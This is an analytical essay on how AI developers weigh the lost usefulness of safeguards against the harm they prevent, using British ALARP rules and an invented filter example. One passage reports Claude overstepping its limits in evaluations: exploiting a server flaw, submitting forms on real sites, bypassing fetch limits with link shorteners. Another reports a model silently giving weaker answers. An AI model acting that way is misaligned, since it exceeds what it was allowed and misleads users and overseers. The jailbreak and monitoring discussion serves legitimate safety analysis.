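AI developers measure some of the losses their safeguards cause, such as how many harmless requests a model refuses. They rarely put a value on those losses or compare them with the harm prevented, though ORR would expect a railway to do so. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described several of its recent decisions in detail, though it has an obvious interest in presenting them well.

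### What filters and missing knowledge cost

Many safeguards rely on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. A stricter classifier misses fewer dangerous requests but blocks more harmless ones, which are called false positives.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a model for Anthropic against 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Adding classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that worked from 86% to 4.4%. The protected model also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and needed 23.7% more computing power.

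If the classifiers add 23.7% to the computing needed for each request, a company with a fixed number of chips can answer about 19% fewer requests. This loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees a refusal. On these figures, the classifiers could reduce use of the model far more through the extra computing than through false positives. Better engineering can reduce the extra computing without weakening the safeguard.

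Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, some with text about dangerous biology and some without it. The models trained without it did no worse on unrelated tasks. They were also resistant to relearning it, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats.

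However, filtering withholds the same knowledge from vaccine researchers as from attackers, and the developer can't restore it for an approved laboratory as easily as it can switch off a classifier. The filtered models could still use information supplied with a question, so a researcher or an attacker who already had the missing papers could paste them into the prompt.

### One model under two names

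In November 2026 Anthropic released one model as two products, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, "which allows us to make it available to all users", according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards in those fields.

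Both products use the same model, so any real gap between their scores comes from the safeguards. The table's coding scores come from Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the previous version in September 2026, and the science scores come from Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

| Test | Mythos | Fable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (coding), version 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 points |
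| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (research), version 5.2 | 75.3% | 74.6% | 0.7 points |

On the coding test, the safeguards lowered Fable's score by the equivalent of about one in twelve of the tasks that Mythos completed. The gap on the science test may be due to chance alone, because the standard error was 3.5 to 4.5 points when Anthropic ran that test on the previous version.

The size of a gap also depends on what happens after a safeguard intervenes. Fable usually passes the request to a less capable Claude model, which Anthropic calls a fallback and which may still complete the task. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic instead gave Fable 5.1 a zero whenever a safeguard intervened. This overstates the loss if the weaker model would have given the user a decent answer.

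The loss is much larger within the restricted fields. In *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the June announcement of the first versions, Anthropic reported that its classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks. That result measures both the reduction in risk and the loss of capability. The classifiers block requests from a criminal trying to break into a bank's computers, and they also block the similar requests of a security firm hired by the bank to attempt the same break-in.

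The safeguards were also hard to get round. Outside testers searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would let a user work as if the safeguards weren't there. Fable 5 also refused every harmful hacking request from another outside organisation, which tested it with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief testing period.

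An excluded user's loss depends on the next best tool available to them. In a test of protein design, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5, a cheaper Claude model, scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A laboratory that could use Opus without safeguards but not Mythos would be only 2.5 points worse off. On a hacking test, the same comparison gives a gap of 8.7 points. A laboratory with access to neither model would lose much more, and the price or prestige of the withheld model would be a poor guide to how much.

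### Who bears the loss?

At the June launch, Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average doesn't show how the interventions are spread across users. If 1,000 people each use the model 20 times a month, a 4% rate affects 800 sessions. If those sessions are spread evenly, the safeguards intervene less than once a month for most people. If they all belong to 40 biologists, those biologists can't use the model for their work at all.

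Biologists bore a large part of the lost capability. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) says the company deliberately launched Fable 5 "with almost all biology queries blocked". Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. If people had been asking the same questions throughout, at least about 85 of every 100 earlier fallbacks had blocked something Anthropic later allowed.

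Most of the improvement was in everyday questions, such as what a blood test means. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, so a working virologist may have noticed hardly any difference. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable wasn't "yet usable for professional biology research". In September the company described the 85% more narrowly, as a reduction in fallbacks on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology.

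Protein design shows some of what such a researcher was missing. Across 12 targets, nearly half of the protein binders that Mythos 5.1 designed worked in the laboratory, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field. To get five working binders, a team would have to make about 10 designs at Mythos 5.1's rate, but 33 to 50 at the typical rate. Only a set of American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 at the time, so an equally skilled and honest European team had to do the extra work.

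In cybersecurity, Anthropic reported about 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with its predecessor. This was partly because the company had accepted a risk it previously refused, by letting Fable look for weaknesses in software, though not write code to exploit them. The 60% combines the effect of greater classifier accuracy, which is a pure gain for users, with that of greater permissiveness, which may also help some attackers.

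Fable 5 also restricted help with AI research. At first it gave weaker answers without telling the user, and Anthropic changed this to a visible fallback after complaints, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. One argument for hiding a restriction is that an attacker who doesn't know about it has less reason to try again. But an honest researcher may rely on a bad answer when another company's model could have given a better one. Users who don't know they got a weaker answer can't complain about it, so the developer also loses its best evidence of false positives.

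Anthropic at first required business customers to let it keep their Fable 5 traffic for 30 days so that it could detect complex attacks. Companies whose own rules forbade this storage couldn't use the model, even for harmless work. By September, eligible customers could use it without the storage, and Anthropic was developing a system that would keep the data on the customer's own cloud servers.

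### Releasing early behind a broad filter

Anthropic acknowledged that the biology restrictions had drawbacks. At launch it said its priority was to release Fable safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". In August it explained that the alternative was to hold the model back until the classifiers were more precise, which would have delayed access for everyone by "weeks or months".

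Suppose a model is worth £1m a day to its users, and 4% of that comes from biology. Delaying its release by 60 days to wait for a precise classifier would cost users £60m. Releasing it immediately with biology blocked would cost them £2.4m over that period. A broad filter can therefore preserve far more capability than a delay, even if it frustrates the people it affects.

That comparison is only with waiting. Anthropic could also have released Fable with a narrower biology filter, and to reject that option it needed to compare part of the £2.4m with the harm that the narrower filter would have let through. It argued that misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic". This weighs lost usefulness against risk, probably more clearly than any of the other decisions do, but Anthropic gave no estimate of how likely a catastrophe was. So little is known about that probability that a single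 figure might have been falsely precise. A range would still have helped, by showing how likely a catastrophe had to be to justify turning away people with questions about their blood tests.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives another reason for a broad filter. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Many jailbreaks get only slightly past a classifier. When the margin is wide, someone who gets that far reaches only harmless material, and must get much further to reach anything dangerous.

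So some false positives are deliberate. A developer that counted them all as mistakes would underestimate the protection it gave up by removing them. The safety margin they provide isn't fixed, though, because a classifier that is harder to jailbreak needs a smaller one.

### Nineteen days without the model

Three days after the June launch, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals immediately, wherever they were. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

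The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software weaknesses and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic repeated the work with other models and found that several less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same weaknesses, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

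If Anthropic is right, the suspension took a highly capable model away from all its users to block help that was freely available elsewhere. But the company was defending its own product, and officials couldn't be sure in the first few days that the technique gave users nothing beyond that help. That uncertainty justifies a short suspension better than a long one, because Anthropic and the government could test the technique while the models were unavailable.

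The lasting loss came from the repair. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. There is some tension in Anthropic's account, because if the technique exposed nothing dangerous, blocking it did little for safety, and programmers put up with the extra false positives mainly so that the model could return. The company may have had no choice, but the classifier is a poor example of a safeguard chosen because its safety benefit was worth the loss.

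Together with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. One of its four criteria is how much a jailbreak lets the user do beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, already allow. The others are how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still need, and how easily someone could find the jailbreak.

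Amazon's technique would score low on the first of those criteria, which seems right. But under that criterion, a jailbreak also counts as less severe whenever a competitor releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic could then respond less urgently without changing its own rules.

### Restrictions on the companies' own work

Developers also restrict what their models may do inside the company. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were pausing some training, slowing some releases and giving some models to selected partners first. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and cut off most outbound internet traffic. OpenAI had introduced monitoring that alerts its safety and security teams within 30 minutes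 of a worrying action and pauses the activity if they can't resolve the alert in that time.

When engineers are assigned to safety work, the company gives up the product improvements they would otherwise have made. Customers notice only that features arrive later, if they notice at all, and a company that counts only blocked requests will miss this loss.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) lists cases in which Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or reached data behind a fee or an access token. In others, it used link-shortening services to avoid limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world effects.

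Anthropic suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) reports that the suspension will last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, which are models that take actions by themselves, such as filling in forms or running programs.

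Customers lost nothing directly, so this was a much easier decision than taking a product away from them, but it made the tests worse. Customers' agents use the live internet, and an evaluation without it may not show how a model behaves when a real website obstructs it. Anthropic discovered some of these problems because the websites were real. The safeguard could therefore reduce the danger to other people's websites today but increase the danger from a model that Anthropic releases next year.

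Realistic copies of websites would recover some of what the tests have lost. Anthropic may already be adapting, since its November results for computer use came from an offline set of tasks. If "guarantee" is read strictly, the suspension would be permanent, because no current method can guarantee how an agent will behave. It would be more workable to require the new controls to pass a specific test.

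OpenAI gave up more when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Reuters reported that the model, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Customers still had GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only whatever the new version would have added. That loss lasted a month or two, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

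The reported reason was that the model failed a standard. This is a different kind of decision from Anthropic's on biology, because a model that fails a fixed standard stays unreleased however useful it is. Such a decision is easier to defend against commercial pressure, but usefulness still has to be weighed at some point, and OpenAI probably weighed it when deciding how strict the standard should be.

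### What the written rules weigh

The developers' published safety frameworks work mostly in this second way. They set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and require stronger safeguards for any model that crosses one. Anthropic, for example, found Mythos 5.1 better at biology than Mythos 5, but kept the same safeguards because it judged that the model "still falls short of the next risk tier" in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The model's value to scientists isn't part of that reasoning. That value gave Anthropic a motive to set up an access programme for scientists, but couldn't change the threshold.

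A threshold only resists commercial pressure if people can tell when a model has crossed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached Anthropic's second biology threshold, but asked what result would have counted as reaching it. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants working on a problem about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) thought they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

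These results could support either decision. Mowshowitz called such assessments "a function of vibes", though he thought they usually came out right. A developer with a valuable model to release will be tempted to interpret an ambiguous result in the model's favour, so the model's usefulness affects the decision even though the rule leaves it out. The Ministry of Defence warned its project teams about a similar problem, changing their tolerability criteria.

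OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, also uses thresholds. Before OpenAI releases a model with what it calls High capability in an area such as biology, it must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. In the revision, OpenAI added that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

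Google DeepMind said in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 that some safeguards would be much less valuable to society unless every relevant developer adopted them, and that its own adoption might depend on what the others did. Anthropic's 2025 policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, provided that the company acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take.

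None of these provisions explicitly counts lost usefulness as a cost. They rest on the argument that if an attacker can get the same help from another company's model, one developer's safeguard prevents less harm, while its own customers lose as much as before. That argument is sound, but each developer can cite the others' weaker safeguards, and the standard then falls to that of the least careful company, even though all of them would have preferred a stricter one. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor slows this decline but doesn't stop it, because the next company can set its own standard by OpenAI's.

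The European Union published its code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter agree to assess a model's systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public, and to go ahead only if they judge those risks acceptable. Each developer describes and justifies its own criteria for what is acceptable, so two companies could sign the same code and give up very different amounts of capability to comply with it.

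JSP 936 (2024), the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, starts from ethical principles rather than capability thresholds. One principle requires teams to consider an AI system's positive and negative effects on people throughout the system's life. For a system that finds roadside bombs, the positive effects would include protecting soldiers. The policy therefore allows usefulness to count in the decision, and in that respect it is closer to the rest of British defence safety than to the AI companies' frameworks.

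### Where "reasonably practicable" already applies to AI

Existing British law applies the ALARP test to some uses of AI. HSE expects an employer whose use of AI affects health and safety to assess the risk and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. A warehouse that installs AI-controlled forklifts has the same duty as one with ordinary forklifts. If slowing the AI-controlled forklifts near people would prevent injuries, the warehouse has to weigh slower deliveries as part of the sacrifice.

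HSE's approach covers AI as workplace equipment, whereas the safeguards on Fable are mainly meant to stop a stranger from using the model to attack someone else, possibly in another country. The approach gives a warehouse manager a familiar way to think about a slow forklift, and the manager can compare the lost speed with a count of collisions. Anthropic has no such count of biological attacks to compare with the questions it refused.

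## What would the defence and rail rules ask of a restricted AI model?

A developer without a count of attacks can still work from an assumed risk and check which assumptions change the answer. The case below, including every figure, is invented.

A company sells access to an AI model and runs a filter that blocks most questions about biology. Each year the filter costs £5m to run and loses the company £15m in net revenue. Users also lose £60m of benefit beyond what they would have paid, since a £20 answer may save a laboratory £100 of work. The filter removes a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 that somebody uses the model to kill a million people. In nearly every year nobody would have died even without the filter, but on average it prevents ten deaths a year. At a round VPF of £2m, that is a safety benefit of £20m a year.

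### The same filter under two rules

Under ORR's 2016 rule, the company would count only its own losses of £20m, so the ratio of sacrifice to benefit would be 1. If it counted lost function directly, as UK defence guidance allows, it would add the users' losses of £60m, raising the sacrifice to £80m and the ratio to 4.

The £60m has to exclude what users pay. Suppose users would have paid £20m for the blocked answers, and the company would have spent £5m producing them. That leaves the £15m of net revenue. The answers would have been worth £80m to users, which is the £60m plus the £20m they would have paid. A company that added the £80m to the £15m would count the £20m twice.

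If the chance is ten times smaller, at 1 in a million, the filter prevents one expected death a year. Preventing that death is valued at £2m, so the ratios rise to 10 and 40.

| Disproportion factor | 1 in 100,000, company's losses only | 1 in 100,000, users' losses too | 1 in a million, company's losses only | 1 in a million, users' losses too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Required | May refuse | May refuse | May refuse |
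| 3 | Required | May refuse | May refuse | May refuse |
| 5 | Required | Required | May refuse | May refuse |
| 10 | Required | Required | Required, but only just | May refuse |

At the higher chance, counting users' losses changes the answer only if the factor is below 4. HSE's rule of thumb is a factor of 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones, so the company has to decide whether this risk is low or high.

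Ten expected deaths a year among eight billion people puts each person's yearly risk at about 1 in 800 million, but a single attack would kill a million people. DE&S reports HSE's view that judgements of gross disproportion should reflect that society is more averse to one accident that kills ten people than to ten accidents that kill one each. On that view, the company should use a factor near 10 and keep the filter.

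Under ORR's guidance, a company that already runs the filter couldn't use the ratio alone to justify switching it off, even where the table's entry is "may refuse".

### Is the risk tolerable in the first place?

The ratio determines only whether the filter is reasonably practicable. The defence rules also require the remaining risk to be tolerable. If the risk of this attack is not tolerable, the company has to keep the filter, whether the ratio is 4 or 40.

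*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares the limits that regulators in other industries set for accidents with many deaths. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, the acceptable yearly chance ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The Dutch nuclear limit is 1 in 100,000 for ten deaths and falls with the square of the number killed. Extended to a million deaths, the limit would be 1 in a quadrillion, and the invented attack is ten billion times as likely as that.

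Nobody could show that a general-purpose AI model meets a limit of 1 in a quadrillion, and the Dutch authorities wrote their formula for reactors, not for crimes that strangers commit with a product. But even the loosest limit in the comparison is only a tenth of the invented chance, and it applies to an accident a thousand times smaller. A company that refused the filter because the ratio was 4 would leave in place a risk that these regulators would almost certainly reject.

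Koessler and colleagues think that whoever sets a risk limit should consider the benefits of the activity, so a regulator could reasonably allow more risk from a very useful technology. Once the limit is in force, though, a company can't cite the benefits again to justify exceeding it.

### What the defence conditions would add

Suppose the company accepts that the filter is justified but wants to relax it while engineers build a more precise one. This is like flying an aircraft before its permanent fix is ready, and DE&S would attach conditions.

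The company would have to state specifically what it needs the lost function for. It might be enough to say that twelve named vaccine laboratories need answers about one family of viruses until an outbreak ends, but "Science needs this model" is too broad. The company would also have to state what the need excludes, such as anonymous users and other viruses.

It would then have to find the narrowest restriction that controls the risk. Suppose the filter has two parts, and the company charges the £5m running cost to the part that covers advanced laboratory work:

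| Part of the filter | Sacrifice | Safety benefit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday medicine and teaching | £50m | £1m | 50 |
| Advanced laboratory work | £30m | £19m | 1.6 |
| Whole filter | £80m | £20m | 4 |

With a factor of 3, the company could refuse the filter as a whole but would have to keep the part that covers laboratory work. It could drop the everyday part even with a factor of 10. The £1m must include any protection the wider filter gives by keeping jailbreaks further from dangerous material, or the company will drop too much of the filter.

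The vaccine laboratories are still blocked, so the dated plan should set out how to let them in. Suppose that checking the identity of professional users would cost £8m a year, let in no attackers, and recover £5m of net revenue and £20m of benefit to users. The checks would lose the company £3m a year, so it would have no commercial reason to introduce them. Counting the benefit to users as well, they would recover £25m a year for £8m.

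ALARP alone doesn't oblige the company to pay for the checks, because they restore function without reducing risk. DE&S's conditions would oblige it to pay if it wanted to let the laboratories in before the checks were ready, because it would need a fully costed programme with a date. If it missed the date for lack of money, it would have to block the laboratories again. Consistency also favours paying, because a company that counts users' losses when it refuses a safeguard should also count them when it decides whether to pay for a better one.

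Finally, somebody senior would have to accept the remaining risk. The Ministry of Defence's risk matrix for military aircraft is a poor guide to how senior that person should be, because it counts a million public deaths the same as one, and its lowest likelihood category covers anything unlikely to happen within ten years. The invented attack would therefore rate as a medium risk, the same as a 1-in-50 yearly chance of killing one passer-by. The ministry's separate rule on societal concern corrects this by sending such risks to a senior duty holder and involving the Secretary of State.

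A company's nearest equivalent to a minister is its board. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a risk threshold could oblige a developer to notify its board or a regulator, who might have a veto. But a board differs from a minister because directors answer to shareholders, who lose £20m a year to the filter, while a minister answers to at least some of the people the attack might kill.

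### The argument for counting lost AI capability

Safety engineers have proposed ALARP for AI for several years. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) recommended it for choosing safeguards on models that write code. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, recommend it for the most advanced models generally. Counting lost capability as part of the sacrifice is a further step, and the argument for it needs five premises:

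1. A safety rule should weigh what a precaution sacrifices as well as the risk it removes.
2. Useful work that a safeguard prevents is a sacrifice, whoever would have benefited.
3. A developer may rely on that sacrifice as the armed forces and railways do, although it is a business and the people at risk have not agreed to the danger.
4. Somebody can estimate the risk well enough to compare it with the sacrifice.
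5. Somebody can detect and correct a wrong decision before it does irreparable harm.

If all five hold, a developer may refuse or relax a safeguard once the lost capability and other costs are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

The premise about weighing is the easiest to defend. The alternative is a rule like the one the European Commission proposed in its AI Act, which required risks from high-risk systems to be reduced "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, objected that the amount of risk society bears would then depend on a vague "state of the art". They suggested ALARP as a compromise between the Commission's wording and the European Parliament's "as far as technically feasible". Read literally, the Commission's wording would require the company to add the hypothetical filter, whatever its drawbacks, and then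 to withdraw the model, since withdrawal is always possible.

### Lost work is a real loss

A student who can't get an explanation of how vaccines work loses something, even if the company loses only a few pence. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025), which applies the test to complex models in engineering, warns that too much pessimism blocks advances that could benefit society. When it compares a model with the alternatives, it includes the benefits of using the model.

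Revenue is a poor measure of those benefits. Koessler and colleagues describe how maritime regulators used company revenues to measure benefit when working out an acceptable ratio of risk to benefit. They doubt this would suit AI, because fundamental scientific advances may never show up in a developer's revenue. In the invented case, net revenue accounts for only £15m of the £75m that the company and its users lose.

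Some of the lost work would also have protected people. Suppose £10m of the users' £60m is the value of five lives a year that the blocked medical research would have saved. Those five deaths should be counted on the risk side, one for one. The filter then prevents a net five deaths, worth £10m, at a sacrifice of £70m, which gives a ratio of 7. With a factor of 5, the company may refuse a filter it would otherwise have had to keep.

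The evidence for those five lives should be as strong as the evidence for the attack. That standard is demanding for a helicopter with a known fault, but not for a restricted AI model, because the attack is itself a guess. A company could offset one guess with another to get whichever answer it preferred. It should at least name the research and explain why nobody could do it without the model.

Users may also be able to switch to another model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that a model anyone can download adds little risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible, and the same is true of benefits. If four-fifths of honest users and four-fifths of attackers could switch to an equally good rival, the combined loss to users and the industry would fall from £75m to £15m, and the safety benefit would fall from £20m to £4m. With the £5m running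 cost included, the ratio of costs to safety benefit would be 5, much the same as before. A developer that argues that attackers can switch therefore has to accept that most of its customers can too.

### A business, and people who never agreed

In *Watt*, Lord Justice Denning said the injured fireman would have won his case if he had been working for a commercial business and there had been no emergency. An AI developer is usually a business, and most blocked questions don't involve an emergency.

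Train companies are businesses too, and ORR let them count lost fares. But under ORR's rule an AI company could count only its own losses, and on those figures it would have to keep the invented filter whatever factor is applied. It could count its users' £60m only under the defence rule. The ministry can count lost capability because it acts for the public and arguably bears the loss itself. Neither reason fits a company whose customers bear most of the loss, so the argument for AI relies on the wider defence rule without the public duty that justified it.

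One reply is that a vaccine is worth the same whether a company or a government laboratory supplied the model that helped design it. That seems right, and it is a good reason to count users' losses somewhere in the decision. But the company isn't a reliable judge of how large those losses are, because it gains £20m a year if it can justify dropping the filter. An independent survey of blocked laboratories would be better evidence than the company's own estimate.

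The people at risk also differ. Aircrew train for the danger, and DE&S allows a stricter limit for the general public than for trained personnel. Rail passengers get a journey in return for the risk they take. The people killed in the invented attack would not have agreed to the risk, and many would never have used the model.

However, ALARP has never depended on consent. It already applies to people who live beside chemical plants and had no say in the risk. Lack of consent is a reason for a higher factor, and HSE's factors are 3 for workers and 10 for high risks to the public. In the invented case, with users' losses included, the company may refuse the filter at a factor of 3 but must keep it at 10. A developer that counts lost capability as the armed forces do shouldn't also use the factor of 3, which suits military crews.

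### Competition as an operational imperative

Developers may argue that they can't adopt a safeguard their rivals don't have. A passage quoted in the LessWrong post *responsible scaling policy v3* makes the argument on safety grounds that rules nobody can fully enforce may hold back responsible developers while irresponsible ones "rush forward with dangerous AI". It suggests that early voluntary commitments could include escape clauses.

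This resembles DE&S's exceptional circumstances, in which stopping an activity would endanger safety or national security more than continuing. To qualify, the company would have to identify the rival, explain what harm the rival's lead would cause, and show that relaxing the biology filter would prevent it. The case looks weak, because letting the public ask about viruses would do little to keep the company ahead except bring in £15m a year, and losing market share doesn't endanger national security.

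*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: how heavily a developer discounts the future, how much of the danger falls on others, and the contest itself. Only the contest resembles a military need. The danger to others is a reason to distrust the developer's judgement, because a company that bears little of the harm will accept too much danger.

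Some experimental evidence suggests that competitors judge badly under this pressure. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind in a simple race tended to make unsafe choices. The race was short, the main findings came from exploratory analysis, and the study focused on risks to the players themselves. A real developer would also endanger other people, which might make it more or less careful. Still, developers that are falling behind may be the most likely to claim an imperative.

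Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that AI companies and some safety organisations use a supposed arms race with China to justify lower safety standards. They point out that Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer, developed methods for setting limits on risk during a real arms race with the Soviet Union. They also argue that unreliable AI would weaken the armed forces that adopted it. If so, some safeguards would add capability, as a more reliable engine does. That argument is strong for a targeting system, but it doesn't apply to a filter that only stops people from asking questions.

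The imperative is also circular. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. If ten developers each accept a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of the invented attack, the combined chance is about 1 in 10,000, or 100 expected deaths a year. Each could truthfully say it added little to the risk from the other nine.

DE&S requires limits that cover the combined risk from several pieces of equipment, so that one project doesn't use up "the entire risk budget". AI has no agreed limit of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before judging models by how much risk they add, because small additions could otherwise build up indefinitely. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, find that developers instead measure added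 risk from different starting points, including their own previous models and their competitors' models.

Developers can still show restraint despite competition. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused its largest planned training run of one kind while it strengthened its safeguards. In *ai policy window*, OpenAI also promises to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, even if its own models then improve more slowly. An international agreement on this would weaken the claim of necessity, since a developer would have less reason to fear that its rivals were continuing.

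### When nobody agrees on the probability

The invented case assumes a 1 in 100,000 chance of the attack, but no record of attacks could confirm that figure. The company can instead ask how likely the attack must be before the rules require the filter.

| Disproportion factor | Company's losses only | Users' losses too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 75,000 |
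| 10 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 250,000 |

These chances differ by a factor of 20 from the most permissive cell to the strictest. Experts on a kind of attack that has never happened could easily disagree by more than that. If one expert puts the chance at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100 million, the first would keep the filter under every rule in the table and the second would drop it under every rule. Whether to count users' losses therefore matters only if the plausible estimates fall within or close to the range in the table.

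Ziosi and colleagues consider CBA poorly suited to highly uncertain decisions about safety, partly because it handles unquantifiable harms poorly. They describe an alternative called robust decision making, which involves testing each option against many possible futures. For the filter, the company might compare keeping it, narrowing it and dropping it at chances from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million. Narrowing it might do reasonably well across most of that range, even if it were the best choice at only a few points.

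Koessler and colleagues would let estimates of AI risk inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates become more reliable. They also expect companies to produce conveniently low figures. As one remedy, they suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, from the idea to the release of a weapon, so that nobody estimates the total directly. This makes the result harder to bias deliberately, but somebody still has to combine the estimates, and small errors at each of five stages can compound into a large one.

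### Harm that cannot be undone

Railways learned a great deal from accidents such as Ladbroke Grove and Carmont, but a wrong decision about the invented filter might become apparent only after a million people had died.

Removing a filter the company needed is therefore harder to correct than keeping one it didn't need. The company can remove an unneeded filter next month and stop most of the loss, but it can't undo an attack. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for more serious and less reversible harms. Some lost work is also irreversible, such as a treatment that arrives a year late for a dying patient, but those deaths already count on the risk side.

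Extinction would be a harder case because, as Feakins and colleagues note, even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would seem infinitely severe in an ordinary risk assessment. They think ALARP eases the problem, since a developer may stop reducing a risk when more effort would be grossly disproportionate to the safety benefit. But if the harm is infinite, any measure that makes it less likely has an infinite safety benefit, and no finite sacrifice can be disproportionate to that. ALARP therefore helps only if somebody puts a finite value on the harm or judges proportionality without arithmetic.

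Giving extinction a finite value doesn't help much either. Eight billion lives at £2m each come to £16 quadrillion, not counting future generations. An £80m sacrifice would pass even an ordinary appraisal if it removed a 1 in 200 million yearly chance of extinction. No method can distinguish that chance from one a hundred times smaller, so the calculation would support almost any safeguard somebody could connect to extinction. That is a reason to demand, before doing any sums, a plausible account of how the safeguard would prevent the catastrophe.

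### Who checks the developer?

In every British precedent, someone outside the organisation making the decision can challenge it. Courts can overrule a railway or the ministry, ORR can serve notices on Network Rail, and a coroner publicly contradicted the ministry over the Nimrod. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in American aviation the regulator, not the companies, decides how often catastrophic accidents are acceptable.

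AI developers mostly write their own limits and can change them. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety frameworks, describes a company that had promised not to release a high-risk model but later allowed release if safeguards reduced the risk to a moderate level. The company disclosed this change. The new rule may be more sensible, since the armed forces also use dangerous equipment once they have controlled the danger. But the company that relaxed the rule also stood to gain from releasing the model.

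Khlaaf and West accept the ALARP principle but object to letting developers decide how much risk is tolerable. They follow Starr, who thought that in a democracy a technical expert's role ends with measuring the risk. Feakins and colleagues give more responsibility to the "risk owner", who decides whether to accept the risk that remains after each precaution. In their example, the owner accepts that a training method may make a model more likely to flatter its users. Leaving that choice to a developer is fairly harmless because users can notice the flattery and go elsewhere, whereas the people whom the invented attack might kill can't avoid the risk that way.

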